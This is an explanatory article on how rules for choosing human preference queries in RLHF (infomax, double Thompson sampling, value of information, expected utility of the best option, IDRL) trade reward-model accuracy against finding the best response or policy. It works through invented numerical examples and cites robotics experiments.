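# Why information-seeking queries can waste human feedback on poor responses, and how to ask about the best responses instead

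## How preference queries train a reward model and a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. Developers use it when nobody can write down a formula for good output, such as a clear explanation or a natural-looking robot gait. People can still compare two attempts and pick the better one, which is usually much easier than producing a good attempt. Early work applied RLHF to agents playing Atari games, with people comparing short stretches of play. The method became widely known through ChatGPT, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as now one part of a longer series of training stages for language models.

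Researchers call the system in training the *policy*, a rule that takes a situation and produces an action. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is a whole response. For a robot, a stretch of behaviour takes the place of a response. A *query* is a question put to a rater, usually which of two responses is better. Lambert estimates that one human answer, called a preference label, costs about a dollar or more in 2026, sometimes above ten dollars, while a label from an AI model costs less than a cent. At those prices, 10,000 human comparisons cost roughly $10,000 to $100,000, so it matters which pairs people see.

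### From a prompt to one bit of feedback

Suppose the prompt asks why the sky is blue. The policy, or several different language models, writes a set of responses, which form the *candidate pool*. A selection rule picks two of them, and a rater reads both and chooses one. The resulting record contains the prompt, the two responses and one bit that records which response the rater chose. Some interfaces let raters grade the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but training commonly reduces the grade to that one bit. The choice is only relative, so both responses may be wrong about the sky.

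The record is added to a dataset, and a training step adjusts the *reward model*, a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and predicts a score for how much people will like the response. It is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one score instead of the next word. The policy is then updated to produce responses with higher scores, and the cycle repeats with new prompts.

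In practice, the loop runs in batches. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) sent out 32 prompts at a time with a pair of responses to each, received one bit of feedback on each pair, updated the reward model, and used the updated model to choose the next 32 pairs. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) divide data gathering into five steps: generate responses, predict their rewards, select a pair, collect the preference, and retrain the reward model. Both groups simulated the human rater, the first with a larger reward model and the second with a large language model. Commercial loops with human raters are slower. Lambert describes weekly batches of labels over a contract of about six weeks. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, and about 31,000 to train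 the policy against that reward model.

The standard way to choose a query involves almost no selection, because the policy writes two responses and the rater compares those two. A rule that selects pairs more deliberately needs an estimate of what the reward model would learn from the rater's answer, and that estimate has to come from the reward model itself.

### The Bradley-Terry model

A reward model outputs scores, while raters give choices. The usual bridge between them is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the scores r(A) and r(B) of two responses into a *preference probability*, the predicted chance that a rater picks A over B:

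P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5. A gap of 1 in A's favour gives about 0.73, a gap of 2 gives 0.88, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. So a rater facing a gap of 1 still picks the lower-scoring response about 27% of the time.

Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices likely under the formula. The penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If the model gives A a probability of 0.73 and the rater picks A, the penalty is 0.31 and the scores move a little further apart. If the rater picks B, the penalty is 1.31 and the push in the opposite direction is almost three times as strong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

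The preference probability depends only on the difference between two scores. Scores of 2 and 1 give the same probability as scores of 102 and 101, so no number of comparisons can distinguish a reward model from one that adds 100 to every score. Because each comparison is between two responses to the same prompt, the added constant can also vary from prompt to prompt. A score of 5 on a poem and a score of 3 on a tax question therefore do not show that the poem is better. Within one prompt, however, differences add up. If response A scores 1 higher than B, and B scores 1 higher than C, then A scores 2 higher than C, and the model predicts that A beats C with probability 0.88, although nobody has compared them.

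That last inference holds only as far as the model's assumptions do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists them: preferences are transitive, a single number for each answer determines them, only the gap between two answers' numbers matters, and judgements of different pairs are independent of one another and unaffected by who is judging. These assumptions often fail in practice. If half the raters like short answers and half like thorough ones, a short and a thorough answer will split the vote evenly, and the model will record a gap of zero, as it would for two answers everyone finds equally good. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the formula as a local approximation to a more complicated process, which seems the right way to treat it.

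### Uncertainty that more answers would remove

A preference probability near 0.5 can have two causes. Raters may be split, so the next rater's choice is close to a coin toss. This is rater noise, or "aleatoric" uncertainty, and more data would only measure it more exactly. Or the reward model may have been trained on too little data to predict which response people favour, and more data would remove this *epistemic uncertainty*.

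*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, mentions time pressure, ambiguity and disagreement between reasonable annotators as sources of noise. The noise can be large. Dwaracherla and colleagues built their simulated rater to imitate a varied group of people, and it gave the same query the same label twice only about 62% of the time on average. A constant reward gap of 1 would produce almost the same figure, 61%.

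Researchers commonly measure the epistemic part by training an *ensemble*, which is several reward models fitted to the same data from different random starting points. Their predictions should differ mainly where the data don't determine the answer. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) found that identically trained members of such an ensemble disagreed about the same prompts and responses.

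In this invented example, a three-member ensemble predicts which response a rater will pick in each of two pairs. One pair is two poems of similar merit, and the training data contain many poems. The other is two answers to an unusual tax question, and the data contain almost no similar questions. The table shows each member's predicted probability that the rater picks the first response in the pair.

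| Pair | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two poems | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Two tax answers | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

The means are identical, and a single reward model that predicted 0.50 for both pairs could not distinguish them. The spread can. All three members expect a coin toss on the poems, so one more vote would teach them next to nothing. On the tax answers they hold three incompatible views. If each view starts with equal weight and a rater picks the first answer, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards member 1, and the average prediction rises from 0.50 to 0.69. (A real system would retrain the members instead of reweighting them, with an effect in the same direction.)

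The same separation works with entropy, which measures unpredictability in bits. *AERO* (2026), a paper on routing queries to raters, describes the standard method, which takes the entropy of the average prediction and subtracts the average entropy of the individual members' predictions. The remainder comes from disagreement between plausible models. For the poems it is 1 − 1 = 0 bits, and for the tax answers it is 1 − 0.69 = 0.31 bits. The subtraction matters when labels are noisy, because a rule based only on total uncertainty would rate the two pairs as equally worth asking about.

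Comparing raw scores can make members seem to disagree when they don't. Suppose three members score a pair of responses at 2 and 1, at 12 and 11, and at −8 and −9. The scores for the first response have a standard deviation of 10, but every member predicts the same preference probability, 0.73, because the gap between the two scores is always 1. The spread comes entirely from the arbitrary constants. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, warns about this and adds a training penalty that keeps scores centred near zero. Comparing gaps or preference probabilities, as in the table, avoids the problem altogether.

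Some of the experiments use an *epistemic neural network*, which takes an index as an additional input. Each value of the index yields a different plausible reward function. The version that Dwaracherla and colleagues used was effectively an ensemble of ten small networks on top of one frozen language model, with the index selecting one of the ten. During training, a penalty kept each small network near its own random starting point so that they did not all learn the same function.

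Ensembles have limits. *RewardUQ* compared four ways of estimating uncertainty and found that none was consistently best. The underlying model's size and prior training mattered more than the choice of method. Ensemble members can also share the same error. If raters reliably favour longer answers, further labels will make every member more confident that length is good, and the spread between their predictions will shrink. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias, so this problem may matter most with AI labels, which are the cheapest.

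### From scores to a better policy

The simplest way to use a reward model is *best-of-N*. The policy writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. The policy does not change. Increasing N gives the reward model more influence over the result and moves it further from what the policy would have written on its own. Best-of-N is also convenient for experiments because it doesn't require a separate training run with its own settings to tune.

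Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Because the reward model is imperfect, developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

objective = average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The optimal policy under this objective multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If the starting model produces two responses equally often and their rewards differ by 1, the optimal policy produces the better one about 2.7 times as often as the other at β = 1, and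 about 22,000 times as often at β = 0.1. Comparisons cannot determine a constant added to both rewards, but this constant does not affect either ratio.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses that relation in reverse. It infers from a policy's probabilities the rewards for which the policy would be optimal, so the policy can serve as its own reward model. A response's implicit reward is β times the logarithm of how much more probable the policy has made it than the starting model did, plus a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. The constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which leaves a training rule for the policy alone. This rule raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with the largest adjustments on pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. Training needs no separate reward model and no new responses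 from the policy. Lambert judges that DPO ends up slightly behind reinforcement learning in most comparisons but remains popular because it is much simpler.

DPO trains the policy directly on the two responses in a query. In best-of-N and reinforcement learning, a rater's answer affects the policy only through the reward model, which can generalise from it to responses that no rater has seen. A reward model may still help choose the responses used in DPO. Melikidze and colleagues, for example, use an ensemble to decide which pairs to label, then train a policy on the labelled pairs with DPO.

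### Two goals for a query

A query can help make a reward model better at predicting people's choices across all the responses it might have to score, good and bad, or it can help train a policy whose own responses people prefer. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) treats how well preferences are recovered and how well the system trained on them performs as separate questions, and researchers measure them differently. To test the reward model, they set aside some labelled pairs and count how often it gives the higher score to the response that raters preferred. To test the policy, they compare its responses with those of a baseline, or run it on benchmarks of abilities such as reasoning and truthfulness.

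A perfect reward model would also produce a good policy, so the distinction between the two goals matters only because the query budget runs out long before the model is perfect. A rule therefore has to choose which pairs to query first. Infomax picks the pair whose preference probability is most uncertain, which favours an accurate reward model. Double Thompson sampling compares the top choices of two plausible reward functions, which favours a good policy. Most studies have measured success on only one of these goals. Melikidze and colleagues note this gap in earlier work and score every dataset they collect twice, once by the reward model it produces and once by the policy. Experiments in robotics and with language models between 2021 and 2026 have tested how far the two goals diverge.

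## A worked example: four responses and four rules for choosing the next query

This example uses the question about the blue sky again, with a candidate pool of four responses. A and B are clear explanations, and C and D are muddled. After learning from some earlier comparisons, the reward model gives each response a range of plausible rewards, represented here by a normal distribution with invented numbers.

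| Response | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Range holding about 95% of the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 to 3.0 |
| B | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 to 2.9 |
| C | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.0 to 0.0 |
| D | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.0 to 0.0 |

The beliefs about C and D are wider because raters have compared few muddled explanations. The four beliefs are independent, so learning about one response changes the estimate of another only if a rater compares the two. Raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. Without another query, best-of-N would return A, with an expected reward of 2.0. The chance that C is actually better than A is about 1 in 6,000. The budget allows one more query, and the four responses make six possible pairs.

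### Infomax and the two muddled responses

Infomax chooses the pair (i, j) whose preference probability has the largest standard deviation across the plausible values of the rewards r(i) and r(j). Dwaracherla and colleagues estimated this standard deviation by drawing 30 plausible reward functions and computing the probability under each.

The uncertainty in a preference probability depends on how uncertain the gap between the two rewards is and where that gap is centred. The variances of independent beliefs add, so the gap between C and D has a standard deviation of √(1.0² + 1.0²) = 1.41. It is centred on zero, where the Bradley-Terry curve is steepest, so the preference probability ranges from 0.20 to 0.80 within one standard deviation of the centre. The gap between A and B has a standard deviation of 0.71 and is centred on 0.1, which gives a range of 0.35 to 0.69. The gap between A and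 C has a standard deviation of 1.12, but it is centred on 4, where the curve is almost flat, so the probability ranges only from 0.95 to 0.99. The standard deviations of the probabilities themselves are 0.26 for C-D, 0.16 for A-B and 0.04 for A-C, so infomax selects C and D for the next query.

Melikidze and colleagues define infomax slightly differently, as the gap between an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of the preference probability. With bounds one standard deviation above and below each reward, the gap is 0.76 for C-D, 0.46 for A-B and 0.07 for A-C, so the pairs rank in the same order.

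If the rater prefers C, Bayes' rule raises the mean for C to −1.64 and lowers the mean for D to −2.36. The beliefs about A and B do not change, and the system returns A, as it would have without the query. If the rater prefers D, the two numbers swap and the system still returns A. C would have to beat D roughly ten thousand times in a row before its estimated reward caught up with A's. Dwaracherla and colleagues describe this as a possible limitation of infomax, since it can use queries to refine the estimate for a response that earlier feedback has shown to be poor.

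The queries about C and D do eventually stop. If the two are evenly matched, each answer narrows the belief about the gap between them. After six answers, split three and three, the standard deviation of the C-D probability is 0.165, still just above the 0.159 of A-B. A seventh answer brings it down to 0.155, so the eighth query goes to A and B. By then, seven labels have been used to rank two responses that no user would have seen. A lopsided run of answers would end the C-D queries sooner, because the model's uncertainty about which of the two is worse would fall faster.

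### Double Thompson sampling: two plausible winners

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, tries each option with the probability that it is the best one. Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, extended it to comparisons by sampling twice, once for each side of the pair. Their algorithm keeps a separate belief about every pair, based on counts of wins and losses. The version that Dwaracherla and colleagues used works with reward functions instead:

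1. Draw one plausible reward function and take the response it ranks first.
2. Draw another and take the response that it ranks first.
3. If the two responses are the same, repeat step 2 until they differ.
4. After 30 failed attempts, pick the second response at random.

One draw might give A a reward of 1.8, B 2.3, C −1.1 and D −2.6, so the procedure would select B. The next might give A 2.2 and B 1.7, and it would select A. Across all draws, A comes first 55.6% of the time and B 44.4%. C or D comes first only about once in 12,000 draws, because that requires an unusually high reward for one of them and low rewards for both A and B. The procedure therefore compares A with B in about 9,997 of every 10,000 queries.

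The width of the beliefs about C and D barely affects double Thompson sampling, because uncertainty about a response matters only to the extent that it gives the response some chance of being the best. Double Thompson sampling is therefore a form of *reward-relevant querying*, meaning any rule that favours queries whose answers could change which response or policy the system chooses.

However, the procedure ignores how much better one response is than another. If A and B were almost certainly within 0.01 of each other, it would keep comparing them, even though choosing the worse one would make almost no difference. *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification* (Russo, 2016) proposes a variant for single measurements that also accounts for how far an option is likely to exceed the others.

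### What one answer is worth

The *value of information* puts a number on the stakes. It is the expected reward from choosing after the answer, minus the expected reward from choosing now:

value of a query = E[highest mean reward after the answer] − highest mean reward now

For A and B, the model predicts that the rater will pick A 52.2% of the time. If so, A's mean rises to 2.11, B's falls to 1.79, and the choice stays the same. If the rater picks B, which has a predicted probability of 47.8%, B's mean rises to 2.02 and A's falls to 1.88, so switching to B gains 0.135. The query is therefore worth 0.478 × 0.135, or about 0.064.

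Perfect knowledge of all four rewards would be worth 0.235, nearly four times as much. The difference is due to rater noise. When two responses are this close, a single rater picks the better one only about 63% of the time.

The C-D and B-C queries are worth exactly zero, because no answer to either one changes the system's choice. Comparing A with C is worth about 0.004. The rater usually picks A, which changes nothing, but about 3% of the time the rater picks C. That lowers the estimate for A to 1.77, below the estimate for B, so the system switches to B.

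Computing this quantity directly is slow with many responses, because the system must update all its beliefs and find the new best response for every possible pair and every possible answer. This is trivial with four responses, but Viappiani and Boutilier (2011) report in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* that exact computation took two weeks on a set of 506 products.

### The better of the two responses

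The fourth rule avoids most of that work. The *expected utility of the best option* is the average reward of whichever response in the pair is truly better:

score of a pair = E[max(r(i), r(j))]

Economists call reward *utility*. *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (2022) defined the rule for pairs, and *qEUBO* (Astudillo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) extended it to larger sets. The calculation doesn't require simulating answers or updating beliefs. It gives 2.235 for A-B, 2.000 for A-C, 1.900 for B-C and −1.436 for C-D. Here are all four rules side by side.

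| Pair | Infomax: standard deviation of preference probability | Double Thompson sampling: share of queries | Value of one answer | Expected utility of the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-B | 0.16 | 99.97% | 0.064 | 2.235 |
| A-C or A-D | 0.04 | under 0.01% each | 0.004 | 2.000 |
| B-C or B-D | 0.04 | under 0.01% each | 0 | 1.900 |
| C-D | 0.26 | practically 0 | 0 | −1.436 |

Under broad conditions, a pair of good responses also makes a good query, as Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) proved in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*. They studied shopping systems that show customers a few products, and found that the best set to recommend is also the query whose answer has the highest value of information. Their proof takes any pair and replaces each response with the one the system would recommend if the rater chose it. If raters make no mistakes,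 the new pair's value as a recommendation is at least as high as the old pair's value as a query.

Applying the step to A-C gives A if the rater picks A and B if the rater picks C, so A-C becomes A-B. Repeating the step leaves A-B unchanged. Applying it to C-D gives A after either answer, so the search gets stuck on A paired with itself. Viappiani and Boutilier use this step as a fast search method but warn that its result depends on the starting set. The method took 0.05 seconds on the 506 products.

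Rater noise weakens the theorem. With error-free answers, comparing A and B would reveal which is better and add the full 0.235 to the expected reward. With Bradley-Terry noise, Astudillo and colleagues prove that the pair the rule selects gives an expected reward at most about 0.28 below that of the best error-free query. In the example this guarantees at least 1.96, which is less than the 2.0 available without asking anything. The guarantee is useful only when rewards differ by much more than the noise. The rule can still work when the guarantee is uninformative, as it does here, and in their tests with noisy simulated answers it beat the other rules on all but one problem.

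The simpler rule, the expected utility of the best option, has one advantage over the value of information, which is that it can still rank queries when no single vote would change the choice. If the mean for B is 1.7 instead of 1.9, A stays ahead by about 0.05 even after a vote for B, so the one-step value of A-B is zero. A surprise win for C over A no longer changes the choice either, so all six queries have a value of zero and the value of information cannot distinguish A-B from C-D. Yet perfect knowledge would still be worth 0.157, and two votes for B in a row would change the choice. The expected utility of the best option still ranks A-B first, at 2.157.

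*Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) shows how badly a rule that looks only one step ahead can do. In its example, one option succeeds half the time. A second succeeds either three-quarters or one-quarter of the time, with at most a 25% chance that the higher rate is the true one. A single success cannot raise the second option's estimated success rate above one half, so the rule never tries it, however many rounds remain.

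### Buying labels and paying for mistakes

The right rule also depends on how much harm a poor response does. In statistics, an *arm* is one of several options whose quality can be learned only by trying them. In *best-arm identification*, the learner tries options for a while and then commits to one, and only the quality of that final choice counts. In *regret minimisation*, every trial counts, and regret is the reward lost by not choosing the best option each time.

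RLHF with paid raters is closer to best-arm identification, because a label costs the same whether the rater sees a muddled explanation or a good one. When a chatbot shows its own users two answers and asks which they prefer, the problem is closer to regret minimisation, because those users came for a good answer.

Wu and Liu designed double Thompson sampling to minimise regret. In their setting, a successful algorithm eventually compares the winner with itself. This comparison adds no regret but provides no information, so it is useless to a system that buys labels. The redrawing step in Dwaracherla and colleagues' version prevents such queries and makes the method similar to *top-two Thompson sampling*, which Russo designed for best-arm identification. Russo's method draws a likely winner, keeps drawing until a different option comes up, and then measures one of the two.

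The redrawing matters most late in the process. Once ordinary Thompson sampling gives an option a 95% chance of being best, it tries the others only about once in 20 rounds, so the remaining uncertainty shrinks slowly. In Russo's simulation of five options with success rates from 10% to 50%, ordinary Thompson sampling needed over 60% more measurements than the top-two version to reach 95% confidence in the best option, and over 250% more to reach 99%.

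Russo and Van Roy combine the two concerns in the *information ratio*:

information ratio = (expected regret)² / (expected information about which option is best)

Their method, information-directed sampling, chooses the option, or random mixture of options, with the smallest ratio. Information here means the expected drop, in bits, in the entropy of the belief about which option is best.

For a pair, the ratio uses the average regret of the two responses. The best of the four responses has an expected reward of 2.235, so the average regret is 0.285 for showing A and B and 4.235 for showing C and D. Comparing A and B gives about 0.05 bits of information about which response is best, while comparing C and D gives about 0.00007 bits. The ratio is therefore about 1.6 for A and B and over 200,000 for C and D.

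Most of that difference comes from the denominator. A C-D answer carries about 0.22 bits of information about the rewards, compared with 0.08 for an A-B answer, but almost none of the 0.22 bits concerns which response is best. Russo and Van Roy illustrate the same problem with a shop that can display any number of products to a customer. Displaying everything is always optimal, because the customer then takes their favourite. A rule that also rewards information about the customer's general tastes will withhold the favourite to find out which product comes second, then withhold both to find the third. *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) likewise argues that criteria based on the quality of the decision can often produce better queries than criteria that reduce uncertainty for its own sake.

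### When a poor pair says something about a good pair

This example assumes that beliefs about the four responses are independent. Real reward models score every response with the same network, so an answer about one pair also changes the scores of other responses. A question about poor responses can therefore be worth asking.

Suppose responses A and B are equally good except that A cites one source and B cites none. C cites three sources and D cites none, but both contain an error so serious that neither could be the best response. Let w be the reward that raters attach to each citation, and suppose the system's belief about w is a standard normal distribution. The reward gap is then w between A and B, and 3w between C and D. To choose between A and B, the system only needs to know whether w is positive or negative.

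A rater gives the correct sign about 67% of the time when comparing A with B and about 84% of the time when comparing C with D, because the gap between C and D is three times as large and so easier to see. Asking about C and D is therefore more useful for choosing between A and B, even though the system will never use C or D. The value of information for that choice is 0.34 for a C-D answer and 0.21 for an A-B answer, out of 0.40 for perfect knowledge.

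Infomax and the value of information both correctly choose C-D. Infomax does so because the preference probability is more uncertain for C-D, with a standard deviation of 0.37 against 0.21 for A-B. Double Thompson sampling always compares A with B, because C and D have no chance of coming first, and the expected utility of the best option also favours A-B. These last two rules use the quality of the responses to estimate how useful the answer will be, but when responses share features, comparing better ones doesn't always give a more useful answer. C-D is the better query here only because raters make mistakes. If they never did, either comparison would reveal the sign of w.

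Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016), in *The End of Optimism?*, found a more extreme version. In their setting, each option's reward is a weighted sum of shared features, and the learner observes a noisy reward instead of a comparison. In one example, two options are nearly identical, with rewards of 1 and slightly less than 1. A third has a reward of 0, but that reward depends directly on the one feature weight that decides between the other two. With a gap of 0.01 and a particular choice of the remaining constant, their formulas give 8 log n as the lowest achievable long-run regret over n rounds. Without the third option, it is 200 log n, 25 times as much. Thompson sampling soon stops trying the third option. Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that its long-run regret can be arbitrarily far from the best achievable, and that the same is true of rules that favour options with a high optimistic estimate.

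The information ratio can handle such cases. Russo and Van Roy describe an option that is certainly not the best but whose payoff reveals which other option is best. Thompson sampling never chooses that option and eliminates the others one at a time, while their method chooses it in the first round.

How often this matters for language models depends on whether preferences among poor responses carry over to good ones. Raters may value citations only when the rest of the answer is correct. In that case, comparing C with D provides little information about A and B, and a reward model that assumes otherwise will generalize incorrectly from the comparison. The 84% figure holds only if the same w applies to both pairs.

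### When the model wrongly rules out a good response

The other danger is that the reward model badly underestimates D. Suppose D's true reward is 3.0, perhaps because it is an excellent explanation in an unusual format that earlier raters never saw. D would then be better than A if A is worth the 2.0 the model expects. But the model still estimates D's reward at −2.0 with a standard deviation of 1.0, so the true reward is five standard deviations above the estimate.

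A rater would prefer D to A about 73% of the time, but double Thompson sampling includes D in only about one query in 8,000. If the standard deviation for D were 0.5 instead of 1.0, that rate would fall below one in ten million. The other reward-relevant rules also avoid D, because they all calculate relevance from the current beliefs, under which D appears irrelevant.

Infomax does ask about D, but it pairs D with C. If D beats C ten times in a row, the mean for D rises only from −2.0 to about −0.85, because half of the inferred gap comes from lowering the mean for C. A comparison with A is much more informative, since a single win lifts the mean for D from −2.0 to about −1.1. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the same win lifts it only to about −1.8, so overconfidence both delays the test and weakens its effect.

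The mechanism that leads the learner to overlook D also saves queries elsewhere. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) notes that over T rounds, Thompson sampling tries an option less than once on average if the option's probability of being best is below 1/T. This lets the learner skip options that are unlikely to be best, but it can also make the learner skip the best option if the probabilities are wrong. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) notes that in the worst case, the average loss per round never shrinks to zero.

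Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, measured the effect in a simple setting with two options and two possible descriptions of the world. If the learner initially gives the true description a small probability p, the worst-case regret over T rounds grows in proportion to √(T/p), so making p a hundred times smaller makes that regret ten times larger.

An ensemble protects against this only if at least one of its members doesn't share the error about D. The fourth step of double Thompson sampling gives some accidental protection, because it picks the second response at random when thirty redraws in a row all return A. Once A has a 99% chance of being best, this happens about 74% of the time. But if A and B really differ by only 0.1, reaching 99% takes about 2,000 comparisons.

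A simple remedy is to choose some pairs at random, regardless of the model's estimates. If 5% of queries are random, D appears in a random query about once in every 40 queries, since half of the six possible pairs include it. With a hundred candidates instead of four, a given response appears in a random query only about once in every 1,000 queries.

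## A robot that needs two answers instead of four: learning only what separates good policies

In the blue-sky example, the system only had to pick one of four finished explanations. A robot has to pick a policy, which may take it through thousands of situations, while a rater usually judges only a fragment, such as one object, one position or a few seconds of movement. The rater's answer can teach the system a lot about that fragment without helping it find the best policy. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) gave an early description of this problem in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* and proposed a method, IDRL, for avoiding it.

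The paper's opening example is a robot that collects food for someone in a small grid containing a cherry, an apple, some corn and a pear. The robot can take only four steps, walls block some of the paths, and more food is always better. The robot doesn't know how much the person likes each item, but it can ask for ratings. A method that tries to learn the whole reward function asks about all four items. But only two routes could be the best one. Both collect the cherry and neither collects the pear, so the robot only needs ratings for the apple, which is on one route, and the corn, which is on the other.

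The cherry drops out by subtraction:

(cherry + apple) − (cherry + corn) = apple − corn

Suppose the beliefs about the four ratings are independent, each with a variance of 1. The total for each route then has a variance of 2, and so does the difference between the totals. A rating for the cherry halves the variance of both totals, so a robot trying to predict the totals accurately would ask about the cherry first. But that answer leaves the variance of the difference at 2. A rating for the apple reduces it to 1, and a rating for the corn then reduces it to 0.

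### From plausible rewards to a query

The *return* of a policy is the total reward it collects. If the reward depends only on the robot's situation, the expected return is the reward of each situation multiplied by how often the policy visits it, added up. (Later rewards usually count for slightly less.) Uncertainty about rewards therefore translates directly into uncertainty about returns. IDRL uses this in a loop:

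1. Draw several plausible reward functions from the current beliefs.
2. Find a good policy for each one. These are the candidate policies.
3. Take the two candidates whose difference in return is most uncertain.
4. Out of all available queries, ask the one whose answer is most informative about that difference.
5. Update the beliefs and repeat. At the end, train a policy on the average of the remaining plausible reward functions.

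The first two steps are Thompson sampling, applied to policies instead of responses. In the main version, Lindner and colleagues draw five reward functions and represent beliefs with a Gaussian process, a model in which any set of rewards has a joint normal distribution. This simplifies steps 3 and 4, because the most uncertain difference is the one with the largest variance and the best query is the one that leaves the smallest variance. The remaining variance does not depend on the rater's answer, so the system can rank queries without simulating answers, which computing the value of information would require.

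Double Thompson sampling always shows the rater its two likely winners. In step 4, IDRL can instead ask about anything that helps estimate the difference in value between its two candidates, including a single apple. In the earlier citation example, comparing two badly flawed responses revealed the value of a citation more clearly than comparing two good ones. IDRL would select the good pair in step 3 and then ask about the flawed pair in step 4.

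Step 3 has a weakness: variance doesn't show whether one policy is clearly ahead. If one pair's difference has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, the rule selects it over a pair with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, even though only the second pair leaves real doubt about which policy is better. The sampling in step 1 limits this problem. In the first pair, the weaker policy is better only about 0.6% of the time, so it would appear among five draws at most about 3% of the time.

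### Why the method does not ask which policy is best

Lindner and colleagues considered choosing the query that reveals most about which policy is best. They rejected this partly because the system would have to keep a probability for every possible policy, and there are far too many. One of their test grids has 100 positions and five actions, which allows about 10^70 policies even if the robot always takes the same action in the same position.

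The other reason is that it may not matter which policy is best. A rule that tries to identify the best policy could keep asking about two routes that earn almost the same reward, just as double Thompson sampling can with near-identical responses. IDRL measures uncertainty in units of return, so a pair of policies with nearly equal returns has a small variance, and IDRL instead chooses pairs whose returns could differ more.

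IDRL's name recalls Russo and Van Roy's information-directed sampling, which weighs information against the reward lost while gathering it. IDRL ignores the lost reward, because Lindner and colleagues judge only the final policy and don't penalise queries about bad behaviour.

### Twenty questions in a corridor

The clearest results come from a simulated corridor of 13 cells. A robot starts at one end and has to move to a goal cell and stop there. One version uses a swimming robot and the other a four-legged "ant". The simulated expert rates short clips of movement based on the robot's speed towards the goal. Moving forward is good before the goal and bad after it, so a robot that has only learned to go forward will overshoot.

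The main comparison is with *information gain on the reward*, the counterpart of infomax here, which picks the query whose answer is most uncertain. Another rule, expected improvement, picks clips that might score higher than any seen so far. The table shows the regret after 20 queries, which is how much lower the learned policy's return is than that of a policy trained on the true reward.

| Query rule | Swimmer | Ant |
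|---|---|---|
| Random queries | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain on the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Expected improvement | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| IDRL, candidates updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, updated 4 times | 2.8 | 5 |
| IDRL, updated twice | 5.1 | 8 |
| IDRL, updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

Information gain on the reward did slightly worse than random queries in both corridors, though the gaps are not much larger than the margins of error of 0.5 to 1. IDRL's regret was about 80% to 87% lower than either method's. It began with clips near the starting position, because the candidate policies differed there, and moved along the corridor as the learned policy improved. The other rules spread their queries over the whole corridor, including parts the robot could not yet reach with any learned policy.

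In the last row of the table, the candidate policies are updated only once, at the start, so they reflect how the robot can move but nothing the expert has said. These candidates alone account for about 45% of the improvement over random queries for the swimmer and about a quarter for the ant. The rest comes from revising the candidates as answers arrive.

IDRL achieved this without necessarily learning a more accurate reward model. The reward in the corridor is a weighted sum of 39 features, three for each cell, and 20 ratings are too few to identify all 39 unknown weights, whichever rule is used. The rule only determines which combinations of weights the system learns. In the swimmer's corridor, IDRL's weights were not consistently closer to the true ones overall, yet its policy was much better. In several smaller test environments, its average error across all situations was usually larger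 than the other rules'.

### Where the advantage shrinks

Each of the smaller environments shows a different way to waste a query. In random 10 × 10 grids with 20 objects, walls put some objects out of reach, so their value is irrelevant. In a chain of 20 positions, the robot moves right through the first ten whatever it does, so their rewards cannot affect any decision. A third environment offers two paths. Every position on one is worth 0.8, while the other includes a position worth about 0.9 but averages about 0.6. Searching for the highest single reward therefore directs queries to the wrong path. IDRL found better policies with fewer queries in all three environments, for both ratings and comparisons.

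In a driving task, by contrast, IDRL did only slightly better than information gain on the reward. The hidden reward depends on four features: distance from the lane centre, speed, heading and distance from another car. All four affect how to drive, so probably few queries were wasted on irrelevant knowledge. The available queries also helped the other rules. Lindner and colleagues prepared 200 policies, each trained for a different plausible reward function, and allowed comparisons between any two, so even a rule that ignored quality selected behaviour that some plausible driver would want.

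Lindner and colleagues also tested an earlier rule with a similar aim on the driving task, which Wilde and colleagues had proposed in 2020. This rule compares two policies that each score poorly under the other's reward function. It performed worse than originally reported, and Lindner and colleagues could not find out why because the original code was not public.

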